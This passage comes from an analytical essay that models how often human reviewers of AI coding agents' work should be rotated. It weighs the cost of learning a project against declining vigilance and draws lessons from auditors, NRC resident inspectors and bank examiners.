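Suppose that C is 40 hours, agents produce 2 defects a week, each escaped defect loses the project 20 hours, and the share of defects a reviewer catches falls by 0.005 a week, for example from 0.6 to 0.5 over 20 weeks. These numbers are assumptions. Then h = 2 × 20 × 0.005 = 0.2, and T* = √(80/0.2) = 20 weeks. The project loses 4 hours a week, half to learning and half to habituation. It would lose 10.4 hours a week if reviewers changed every 4 weeks, nearly all of it to learning, and about 6.0 if they changed once a year.

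Any term from 13 to 31 weeks costs at most 10% more than the best one, so a manager can wait for a convenient time to change reviewers, such as the end of a release.

These totals exclude the defects that even a fresh reviewer misses. At a detection probability of 0.6, there are 0.8 such defects a week, and they account for 16 hours, four times as many as all the hours that depend on the length of the term. Raising the detection probability by five percentage points throughout would save 2 hours a week, about as much as cutting the term from 52 weeks to 20. In the restaurant simulations, differences between inspectors also mattered far more than rotation.

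The formula also assumes that the project never ends. On a project of L weeks, one changeover halfway through avoids hL²/4 hours of losses but takes C hours, so it saves time only if L is greater than √(4C/h), or 28 weeks in the example. GitHub's 14.5-week port to Rust would have been too short for even one planned changeover.

### The newcomer's first weeks

The estimate so far assumes that a new reviewer spends 40 hours reading and then performs as well as anyone. At Microsoft, however, reviewers' comments kept improving until about their fifth review of a file. If a newcomer's detection probability falls short by 0.20 in the first week, then by 0.16, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 in the next four, the total shortfall is 0.6 of a week's defects. This adds 0.6 × 2 × 20 = 24 hours to each changeover, raising the total from 40 hours to 64 and T* to √(128/0.2), or about 25 weeks.

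| Term | Context | Habituation | Newcomer's shortfall | Total hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 10.0 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 16.0 |
| 10 weeks | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| 20 weeks | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 25 weeks | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 52 weeks | 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 6.4 |

If learning takes five weeks, a reviewer on a four-week term leaves before finishing it. The five-week figure is a guess, because Microsoft's curve is based on the number of reviews of a single file, not weeks. A reviewer who sees nine pull requests a week might finish learning within days if the pull requests all change the same few files, or take months if they don't.

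The shortfall also limits how much serious defects can shorten the best term. A higher V increases the loss from habituation, but it increases the loss from a newcomer's mistakes in the same proportion. As V grows, the 40 hours of reading become negligible, and T* approaches √(2 × 0.6/0.005), or about 15 weeks. On these assumptions, even the most serious defects don't justify changing reviewers every month.

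### Old defects found at a changeover

A newcomer who rereads accepted work will find more old defects if the predecessor served longer, because more have built up. Suppose the newcomer finds 0.2 old defects for every week the predecessor served, and finding each one saves 10 hours rather than the full 20, because some of the harm is already done. A changeover after 10 weeks then saves 20 hours and one after 20 weeks saves 40, which is 2 hours a week in both cases. The saving lowers the weekly total by the same amount whatever the term, so T* does not change.

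The hours spent rereading cancel out in the same way if the newcomer rereads everything. More realistically, the newcomer has a fixed number of hours for rereading. If they spend 20 hours on the riskiest code and find three old defects worth 10 hours each, the net gain of 10 hours reduces the time lost per changeover from 64 hours to 54, and T* falls from 25 weeks to 23.

The case for shorter terms is stronger when defects do more damage the longer they stay in the project. Examples include a wrong price that customers see every day and a badly chosen database that every later change builds on.

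### How the shape of the decline changes the answer

Engineers have a similar problem with machines, which they can replace too early or too late. *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure* (Nakagawa, 1981) restates a policy that Barlow and Hunter analysed in 1960. The owner replaces a machine at fixed intervals. If it breaks down in between, the owner repairs it just enough to get it running, which leaves it as worn as before. Replacing the machine corresponds to changing reviewers, and a breakdown corresponds to a defect that gets past review. When the breakdown rate rises linearly with the machine's age, the same square-root formula gives the best interval.

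Nakagawa also gives a rule for any rising breakdown rate. At the best replacement interval, the current weekly loss from breakdowns equals the average weekly loss from breakdowns and replacement together. For reviewers, this means keeping someone as long as the extra loss in the current week is below the average weekly loss over their term so far, including the loss from replacement. In the first example, the extra loss reaches 4 hours in week 20, when the average is also 4 hours.

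If detection never declines, the extra loss stays at zero and the project should keep its reviewer. Gipper and colleagues found roughly this in American audits, where quality did not fall over a partner's five-year term, though those audits may be a poor guide to daily review.

A decline that stops can have the same result. Suppose detection falls from 0.6 to 0.5 over the first 20 weeks, as before, and then stays there. A fresh reviewer's detection rate would average 0.05 higher than the old reviewer's over the next 20 weeks, which saves 0.05 × 20 × 40 = 40 hours. That saving offsets only the time spent on the reading, not the newcomer's 24-hour shortfall, so the project should never change reviewers. Yet for the first 20 weeks, this reviewer's record would look identical to that of a reviewer who should be replaced at week 25.

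Audits provide some evidence of such levelling off. Singer and Zhang studied how long errors in companies' accounts went uncorrected. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2018), they found that the benefits of a fresh look were limited to an audit firm's first ten years with a client. Their finding is about whole firms, which replace their own staff during those years.

The restaurant inspections are an extreme case, because almost all of the decline that Jin and Lee found came between the first visit and the second. Suppose a new reviewer detects 15% more than a settled one, but only in the first week's work. If the settled reviewer's detection probability is 0.6, the gain is 0.09, which saves 0.09 × 2 × 20 = 3.6 hours. Each changeover takes 40 hours. For the gain to make up for that time, an escaped defect would have to take up more than about 222 hours.

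Even 222 hours is too low once the newcomer's learning period is included. The newcomer catches an extra 0.09 of a week's defects through fresh attention but misses an extra 0.6 of a week's defects through inexperience. Both effects grow with V, so rotation is a net loss however large V is. The changeover could then be worthwhile only if the newcomer finds old defects by rereading.

Whether a reviewer's decline accelerates affects the best term much less than whether it continues. In the medical device inspections, recall risk rose more steeply at an investigator's third visit than at the second. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball interprets this as a risk of complacency. If a reviewer's shortfall grew with the square of time and still reached 0.1 at week 20, T* would be about 21 weeks instead of 25.

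### When a changeover does not restore attention

The calculation also assumes that every newcomer arrives with fresh attention. Nakagawa analyses maintenance that sometimes fails and leaves the machine as worn as before. If we apply that analysis to the first example, with a 50% chance that the new reviewer is as habituated as the old one, the best term drops from 20 weeks to 11.5 and the weekly loss rises from 4 hours to 6.9. The best term is shorter because each change is another chance to get a fresh reviewer.

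That result assumes that the project never ends and the decline continues indefinitely. Over 52 weeks, keeping one reviewer throughout loses 6.0 hours a week. If every changeover resets the decline, using three reviewers in succession would cut this to 4.0 hours. If half the changeovers fail to do so, the best plan uses two or three reviewers and still loses 5.4 or 5.5 hours a week. That saves only about half an hour a week, before counting the newcomers' shortfalls.

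Reviewers may also become habituated partly to agents' work in general, as limited evidence from people who reviewed several agents suggests. If only a quarter of the decline is tied to the project, swapping reviewers between agent projects affects only a quarter of h, and T* doubles to 40 weeks. If none of the decline is tied to the project, there is no reason to swap reviewers under this formula.

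### Which inputs matter most

In the basic formula, quadrupling d, V or δ halves the best term, and quadrupling C doubles it. The same proportional error in any input changes the best term by the same factor, up or down, so the input the team knows least about matters most. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others, including the learning period, as in the 25-week example. The ranges are also assumptions.

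| Input | Example | Range | Best term | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context cost (C) | 40 hours | 10 to 160 | 18 to 43 weeks | Indirect evidence from newcomers to software teams |
| Defects a week (d) | 2 | 1 to 4 | 32 to 21 weeks | Assumption |
| Hours lost per escaped defect (V) | 20 | 2 to 200 | 65 to 17 weeks | Assumption |
| Weekly fall in detection (δ) | 0.005 | 0 to 0.012 | No change of reviewer to 16 weeks | Guess from reviewers' decisions |
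| Newcomer's total shortfall, in weeks' worth of defects | 0.6 | 0 to 1.2 | 20 to 30 weeks | Guess from comments at Microsoft |

The weekly fall in detection, δ, is the most important unknown, because it alone can remove the reason for changing reviewers. Its range comes from two opposite interpretations of the GitHub data. Yu and colleagues observed reviewers of agents' work for up to 178 days, or about 25 weeks, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved between people's first and last reviews. If the work was just as faulty at the end, and reviewers missed half the defects they used to catch, detection fell from 0.6 to 0.3, or by 0.012 a week. If the agents had improved and the reviewers were right to approve more, δ is zero. The figure of 0.012 isn't a firm upper limit, because most reviewers were probably active for less than 178 days, and the same fall over a shorter time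 would mean a higher δ.

δ should include only declines that last from week to week. The people who refused fewer dangerous commands late in a Claude Code session may have recovered by the next morning, in which case a break would help more than replacing them.

Asking reviewers how careful they feel can't establish how many defects they catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose them. Planting known defects at intervals would measure detection directly.

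A team has better ways to estimate the other inputs. It can get a lower limit for d from its bug reports and a rough V from its records of repair time, if it also counts the harm to users. Because V is an average, one severe defect can dominate it. If 99 escaped defects each cause a loss of 2 hours and one causes a loss of 1,800, V is about 20, but the length of the reviewer's term hardly matters for the 99, and a special check aimed at the hundredth would probably do more good than any rotation.

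### What it costs to learn a project

Figures for how long reviewers take to learn an agent project's context are scarce, and the closest ones come from an experiment with a different purpose. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, compared AI models with people on a few real issues from one of METR's code repositories. The repository's maintainers fixed the issues first, and outside contractors then tried the same ones.

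| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes |

METR reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. This ratio is a poor guide to how long a reviewer needs to learn a project's context, because the extra time was similar on every issue, at about 80 minutes. That looks more like a fixed amount of time added by arriving without context than like slower work throughout. Some contractors didn't know the tools and asked, for instance, what DVC (a data management program) was. At 80 minutes an issue, 40 hours spent learning the context would equal the extra time on 30 issues.

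Samuel Albanie, commenting on the paper, attributes most of the gap to what the maintainers had already learned. He also notes that METR selects its employees for being good at such work, so part of the gap is skill. The comparison covers four issues, one of them slightly altered for the contractor, so it can't separate the two effects.

In a small test within the same experiment, maintainers and contractors scored attempted solutions as if they were pull requests, from 0 (needs a fundamental redesign) to 1 (ready to merge). Contractors took 8 minutes on average and maintainers took 3.5. Maintainers also agreed more closely with one another, with score correlations of 88–91% compared with 50–60% for contractors.

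At nine pull requests a week, the extra 4.5 minutes add up to only about 40 minutes. The disagreement is more worrying, since two people who give the same code very different scores can't both be right. If larger projects are similar, the main problem with changing reviewers is the newcomer's poor judgement in the first weeks, and a manager who counts only reading hours will underestimate this problem. However, these were small changes by models that are now very old, and agreement between maintainers may partly reflect shared blind spots.

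Studies of new developers suggest a longer learning period. In interviews for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019), people generally felt settled in a team after two to six months. One experienced developer felt confident after a month and in full control after two. Two months of full-time learning would be about 350 hours, which would raise T* to 61 weeks. This estimate is too high for most reviewers, because new developers do useful work while they learn, and writing code in an unfamiliar project takes more knowledge than judging it.

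AI may be reducing the time this learning takes. *EngThrive* (2026), a paper on measuring how easily developers can work, reports that an AI tool called FirstMate cut the time new employees took to submit their first pull request by 65%. The tool automated setting up their computers, finding documents and getting an overview of the code. The same cut in C, from 40 hours to 14, would shorten the best term from 25 weeks to just under 20. But submitting a first pull request doesn't show that someone can tell a good design from a bad one, and much of the saving came from setup that a reviewer from the same company has already done.

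Agents also add to what a reviewer must learn. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that practitioners accepted working code before anyone understood it well enough to explain or maintain it, and calls this "comprehension debt". Even a dedicated reviewer must therefore keep learning as the agents work. If every reviewer spends the same 5 hours a week keeping up, the weekly total rises by 5 hours and T* doesn't change. But as the code grows, a new reviewer has more to learn at each changeover. If the project quadruples in size and C rises from 40 hours to 160, the best term grows from 25 weeks to 43, so equal terms would be wrong for at least part of the project.

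The opposite happens if the dedicated reviewer falls behind. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said that using agents left them distant from the code and made checking it harder. One described his understanding as "very surface level" because he had not written the code. A reviewer who has approved months of work with that level of understanding may know little more than a newcomer would after a week of reading, so replacing them would be less of a loss than their time on the project suggests.

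### Theories in which people respond to the rule

Unlike machines, which wear out whatever their owners plan, reviewers may work differently when they know how long they will stay. Several economic models of auditing allow for this.

*The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* (Patterson, Smith and Tiras, 2018) models a possibly dishonest manager who faces either one auditor for two periods or a different auditor in each. More effort makes the auditor more likely to catch fraud but costs more. An auditor who finds nothing in the first period lowers their estimate of the chance that the manager is dishonest. If that estimate was 20% and the auditor would have caught a fraud 60% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.08/0.88, or 9%. If more effort had raised the chance of catching a fraud to 75%, the estimate would fall to 6%.

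An auditor who is staying can use this evidence in both periods, so they have more reason to work hard in the first. They then put less effort into the second period than a new auditor would. In the model, less fraud goes undetected across the two periods than when the auditor changes, even though the drop in effort could look like habituation. A fall in a reviewer's effort therefore doesn't prove that δ is above zero. A reviewer who examined the project's foundations closely in the first month has good reason to spend less time on them in the third.

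Patterson and colleagues assume that auditors weigh evidence perfectly and never become complacent, so their result is a baseline for judging real auditors, not evidence that complacency is rare. The managers in their model also choose how much fraud to commit based on the scrutiny they expect, whereas an ordinary coding mistake doesn't depend on who will review it. They cite a less favourable model by Corona and Randhawa, in which an auditor who missed a fraud and later finds it may keep quiet, because reporting it would expose the earlier failure.

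*Mandatory audit firm rotation: Fresh look versus poor knowledge* (Lu and Sivaramakrishnan, 2009) models auditors who lean towards either caution or optimism, and companies that try to hire one with the leaning they want. In the model, forced rotation leads some companies to make better investment decisions and others to make worse ones. An average across a mixed group of AI agent projects could hide the same split. Rotating reviewers would help most where a manager had picked one for being easy to please, and could do harm where the current reviewer was usefully strict.

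Other models give more reasons to distrust a fixed limit. *Disciplining Role of Auditor Tenure and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* describes conditions under which compulsory rotation would make auditors less independent rather than more. In *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, Cheynel and Zhou (2024) fitted a model to data on audit firms and simulated a limit on their terms. In the simulation, companies changed auditors more often even before reaching the limit, because a relationship that had to end was worth less to them. Cheynel used a related model in *The Consequences of Mandating Auditor Rotation* to estimate that a five-year limit would raise the share of companies changing auditor each year by 12 percentage points, and a ten-year limit by 6.

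In Cheynel and Zhou's simulation, misstatements also increased, partly because new auditors did worse work and partly because audit firms chose to provide lower quality under the limit. The square-root formula leaves out this second effect because it assumes every reviewer spends a fixed C hours learning the project. A reviewer who knows they will leave in 12 weeks might spend 20 hours on this and skip the other 20. If that lowered their detection probability by 0.1 for the whole term, the project would save 20 hours of reading and lose 48 to escaped defects.

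## Arrangements that combine continuity with change

The formula for the best term assumes that one person reviews the project at a time and that a changeover replaces that person completely. Teams can instead have two reviewers serve side by side for a while, or keep a dedicated reviewer while someone else checks part of the work.

The table compares how many extra hours these arrangements take over 52 weeks, beyond the 6 hours of ordinary review a week that all of them include. Those 6 hours are enough for nine pull requests at 40 minutes each. The figures assume that anyone who reviews regularly needs 40 hours to learn the project.

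| Arrangement | Extra hours | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer throughout | 40 | 40 |
| A new reviewer every 13 weeks | 160 | 4 × 40 |
| One change at week 26, with two weeks of double reviewing | 92 | 2 × 40 + 2 × 6 |
| Two reviewers who share the work, one replaced at week 26 | 120 | 3 × 40 |
| One reviewer and three outside readings of 15 hours | 85 | 40 + 3 × 15 |
| One reviewer and a colleague who rereads a random 10% | 111 | 2 × 40 + 31 |
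| One reviewer and a colleague who checks long runs of approvals | 102 | 2 × 40 + 22 |

These numbers are illustrative. If a new reviewer needed 10 hours to learn the project, changing reviewers every quarter would take 40 hours, compared with a total of 55 hours with outside readings.

### Overlapping and staggered terms

During an overlap, both reviewers read the same pull requests and the outgoing one still makes the decisions. In the earlier example, a newcomer's detection probability fell short by 0.20 in the first week and 0.16 in the second, and missing all of a week's defects would lose 40 hours. A two-week overlap therefore prevents the loss of up to 14 hours and takes 12 hours of work. The net saving is at most about two hours, although the newcomer also has someone to ask questions.

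Outgoing and incoming reviewers cannot overlap if the outgoing reviewer leaves without notice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which stations resident inspectors at nuclear sites, has tried to plan for this. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) sets a usual overlap of about three months at plants that handle the most sensitive nuclear fuel, and a regional administrator must approve more than six months. But NRC acknowledges that a long overlap is often impractical because people resign or transfer quickly. Managers may then send another qualified inspector or judge whether the newcomer has enough experience to work alone.

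During the overlap, the NRC lets the incoming inspector charge the plant only for direct inspection and covers the rest itself. Managers must also keep the extra person from increasing the hours spent on routine inspections, because the overlap is meant for transferring knowledge.

When reviewers overlap, the newcomer may also learn which parts of the project the outgoing reviewer considers safe and stop checking them, as can happen when auditors shadow each other.

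Staggered terms avoid the need for a special handover period. Two reviewers divide the pull requests between them, and their terms end at different times, so someone who knows the project is always there when a newcomer arrives. The NRC assigns two resident inspectors to sites with one or two reactors and three to sites with three. The policy doesn't require staggered terms, but a site with two inspectors rarely loses both at once. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, reported that 22% of residents left the programme in the worst of the four years he examined. At that rate, if departures were independent, a site with two inspectors would lose both in about one year in 20.

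If two reviewers split the pull requests, each request still has only one reader, and each reviewer may end up knowing only half the project. Having both read everything takes another 312 hours a year, or 6 hours a week. If each catches 60% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, together they would catch about 77%. The additional defects caught would save 6.7 hours a week, slightly more than the extra reading takes, but this doesn't count the time the second reviewer needs to learn the project.

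When reviewers rotate at staggered times, the one who stays may also defend old decisions to the new one, as may happen in audits when only one of the two partners changes. Staggered rotation preserves context partly by giving up some of the new reviewer's fresh perspective.

### Checking the work of a reviewer who stays

Three outside readings a year take 45 hours on top of the dedicated reviewer's time. If each old defect they find saves 10 hours, as in the earlier example, the readings must find five defects a year in total to save more time than they take. At the reading pace of Lucent's developers, an outsider would cover only about 2,250 lines in a 15-hour reading, and so has to concentrate on the main design decisions and the most dangerous code.

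An outsider with 15 hours won't learn what a regular reviewer knows, and will miss defects that depend on the project's history. Sending the same outsider each time would reduce this problem. But in the Florida restaurants, most of a new inspector's extra attention had faded by the second visit, which favours sending someone different. A project could try both by having one outsider return for a second reading and bringing in a new person for the third.

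Random re-review covers ordinary work that an outsider would skip. A colleague rereads a tenth of the approved pull requests, about 47 a year, without knowing in advance which ones. If agents produce two defects a week and the reviewer misses 40% of them, the sample will contain about four missed defects, and the colleague might find one or two. That many finds wouldn't justify 71 extra hours and would be far too few to show whether the reviewer is getting worse.

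The better argument for random rereading is that reviewers may read more carefully when they know a colleague could reread any approval. Raising their detection probability by only 0.05 would save 104 hours a year. Chinese audit partners required more corrections just before a successor took over, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that random rereading has this effect on code reviewers. It won't have this effect if the colleague just approves everything again.

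Yu and colleagues instead proposed that a long run of approvals should trigger a second look. Suppose a colleague rereads five pull requests whenever the reviewer has approved 20 in a row. If the reviewer approves 90% of pull requests and each decision is independent, such a run will occur about once every 72 pull requests, or eight weeks. At an approval rate of 80%, it will occur about once every 429 pull requests, or 48 weeks.

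A small improvement in the agent's work can therefore lead to six times as many checks even if the reviewer is as attentive as before. A reviewer can also avoid a check by asking for a trivial change after the nineteenth approval. Someone who rejects a tenth of the work for poor names but never notices timing errors will trigger no more checks than an excellent reviewer with the same approval rate. Long runs of approvals are a reasonable way to choose which work to reread, but they are weak evidence about the reviewer until someone has reread it.

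### How long a nuclear inspector may stay

The NRC has been adjusting the balance between context and independence for almost 50 years. It began stationing inspectors at plants in 1978 so that they would know local conditions better and could verify what the operators told them. Congress worried that daily contact with a plant's staff would make inspectors less objective, and the agency responded in part by limiting their terms. Callan, then the NRC's top staff official, recounts the changes up to 1997.

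| From | Longest normal term | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Expensive house moves, high staff turnover |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Fear of losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look, a supply of experienced staff for other posts |
| 1998 | 7 years | Savings on moves |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

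The best official review of the costs is a 1983 report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* examined a plan to move all resident inspectors at least every five years. GAO found that residents generally needed one or two years to feel comfortable at a plant, so they would spend 20–40% of a five-year term below their full potential. Some residents said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults they had first noted as isolated, and that these patterns pointed to deeper problems that a series of short-term inspectors might never see.

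Inspectors also lost money when they moved, an average of $7,700 per move by the NRC's estimate, and GAO feared that many would resign. When the agency first told regional inspectors to move to plants, 17% of its reactor operations inspectors left in a year, compared with 3.5% the year before, and each replacement needed 18 to 24 months of training. GAO interviewed only 21 resident inspectors and did not choose them at random, but the departures were documented.

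GAO had found little sign of lost objectivity, and it recommended encouraging moves without requiring them. It also pointed to cheaper measures that some regional offices already used, such as giving an inspector a new supervisor every three years, having supervisors visit monthly, and sending inspectors to another plant for about two weeks. One resident inspector explained that it is easier to judge whether a plant is clean after seeing how clean others are. An agent project could similarly rotate the manager who checks on a reviewer, since the manager needs much less context than the reviewer.

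The NRC dropped the fixed limit in 1984 but restored it four years later. By 1997, ordinary turnover probably accounted for much of the rotation. Residents below the senior grade had been at their current site for an average of 1.36 years. If they had all served five years and left at an even rate, the average would have been 2.5 years.

Staffing problems also prompted the latest extension. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025), NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson wrote that compulsory moves every seven years made the posts hard to fill. The commissioners raised the limit to ten years that September and ordered a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). They did not ask for a comparison of what inspectors find in their third and ninth years, so the longer limit may never produce evidence on habituation.

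The ten-year limit took effect in the NRC's rules for reactors and fuel plants in June 2026. At reactor sites, a successor may now arrive up to 12 months early. An inspector can return to a former site after at least four years in other posts, if a regional administrator documents the reasons.

That condition closes a gap left in 2024, when the agency allowed managers to give an inspector several terms at one plant, even without a break, while keeping the seven-year limit on each term. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) looked into the case of an inspector who had served at one plant, worked for several years on matters involving its operator, and then taken a post at the operator's neighbouring plant. It found no breach of policy but judged the guidance inconsistent. A project that limits reviewers' terms likewise needs to decide whether time on a closely related project counts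 toward the limit.

In addition to the limit, the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and a manager to watch each inspector at work once a year where practicable. The manager considers, among other things, whether the inspector independently verifies what the operator says. A manager of people who review agents' work could likewise watch whether they open and run the code or rely on the agent's description.

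Such measures require few resources but are easy to postpone. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) rates the agency red, the worst rating, for giving resident inspectors experience elsewhere, and attributes this to the government shutdown late in 2025. A project under deadline pressure could similarly cancel its outside readings, because work can continue with the dedicated reviewer.

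### Bank examiners and evaluators at AI companies

Bank regulators have mostly settled on rotating examiners every five years because they worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* describes how a panel of international regulators urged the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to move examiners out of the biggest banks. The panel was particularly concerned about those who had been on site for more than five years. The OCC kept some resident examiners but reduced their number and planned to rotate the rest every five years, according to American Banker's *OCC Plans to Rotate Resident Examiners at Large Banks*.

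The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotates some staff but not others. At small banks, the examiner in charge may lead no more than two examinations in a row, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The case managers who oversee large banks from regional offices have no similar limit. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) recommended that the FDIC consider one, because case managers have a lot of influence over decisions and could grow close to a bank's management.

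The FDIC disagreed, arguing that case managers are a safeguard against captured examiners and rarely visit the banks. GAO kept the recommendation but narrowed it to the largest banks, accepting that a rule for every case manager could be onerous. GAO had interviewed 109 examiners at three agencies but did not test whether long-serving case managers missed more problems. In June 2026, Banking Dive reported that GAO had repeated its request.

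The FDIC's arrangement resembles a project in which the day-to-day reviewer rotates and a supervisor stays to keep the context. It works only if the supervisor doesn't override new reviewers' findings, because doing so can undo the independence that rotation is meant to provide. Some FDIC examiners told GAO that managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them.

Rotation can also become a substitute for measuring independence. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found that the OCC assessed its risk of capture using only the tone of its press coverage and how much its examiners rotated. A team could make the same mistake by reporting that it changes reviewers every quarter without checking what they miss.

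The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet*. If their terms were limited like those of the NRC's resident inspectors, relocation would cost less, because evaluators could often change companies without leaving San Francisco, where several leading AI companies are based. But they would take knowledge of one company's secrets to a competitor, and at first there would be few qualified people to replace them.

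A ten-year limit would have little effect in an industry that replaces its main products several times a year. Each company could have two evaluators with staggered terms, each of whom would work elsewhere for a short period every year. This would preserve more context than replacing evaluators frequently, and a company would find it harder to win over both evaluators than a single one.

### Written records and how to check a handover

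Every arrangement with a second person takes less time if that person can learn from records. Suppose a reviewer spends 15 minutes a week writing down important decisions, the reasons for them and the rejected alternatives. That takes 13 hours a year. If the notes cut a successor's learning time from 40 hours to 25, they save 15 hours at a single changeover and 45 if the reviewer changes every quarter. The notes help even more when someone leaves without warning.

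The records should include disagreements. The 2019 GAO review criticised the OCC for not requiring examiners to document the internal deliberations behind important decisions, and for making them delete drafts of key documents. GAO wanted agencies to keep dissenting views and the evidence that settled them. On an agent project, if the notes record that one reviewer wanted a different database, and why, a newcomer will know which decision to reopen when circumstances change.

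An AI system can prepare most of this from pull requests, instructions and recorded discussions, and update it after every change. The reviewer then has to correct the summary and add reasons that nobody wrote down. A summary that links each statement to the original discussion is safer than a narrative without links, because the newcomer can check it and is less likely to repeat the previous reviewer's errors.

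There is little evidence that such summaries work. The closest recent result is that FirstMate helped new employees get started faster, which doesn't show how well they could judge other people's code. A useful test would be to give half of a group of newcomers an AI-made summary, let the other half read the project unaided for the same number of hours, and compare how many planted defects each half found.

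Nuclear inspectors' handovers offer a model for checking that a new reviewer has learned what the previous one knew. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) says the outgoing inspector should spend at least a week on site with the successor. The successor reads two years of inspection reports, reviews every open issue and completes a checklist within 60 days, which a manager also signs. The two discuss visits to normally inaccessible parts of the plant and when they can next be seen. A reviewer's handover could likewise list the code that no human has read, so that the newcomer knows where to look but can still form their own judgment.

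The newcomer may have misunderstood the subjects even if a signed checklist shows that two people covered them. A stronger check is to have the newcomer review about ten old pull requests without seeing the earlier verdicts. These should include some that the previous reviewer rejected for reasons that aren't visible in the code, such as the plan to store customers' private pages. If the newcomer approves that plan after reading the records, either the privacy problem isn't explained there or the newcomer missed it.

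Others should be pull requests that the previous reviewer approved but that later proved faulty. A newcomer who catches those faults adds something the project lacked. Ten pull requests would take just under seven hours to review at the usual pace. That is too few to estimate a detection probability, but enough to reveal a serious gap in the newcomer's knowledge.

The overlap can serve the same purpose if both reviewers write down their verdicts on new work before comparing them. Seattle's food inspectors did this on their joint visits and often disagreed. On an agent project, some disagreements will show what the newcomer still has to learn and others what the outgoing reviewer has stopped noticing. Full agreement after two weeks isn't proof of a good handover, since the newcomer may just have learned to give the same answers.
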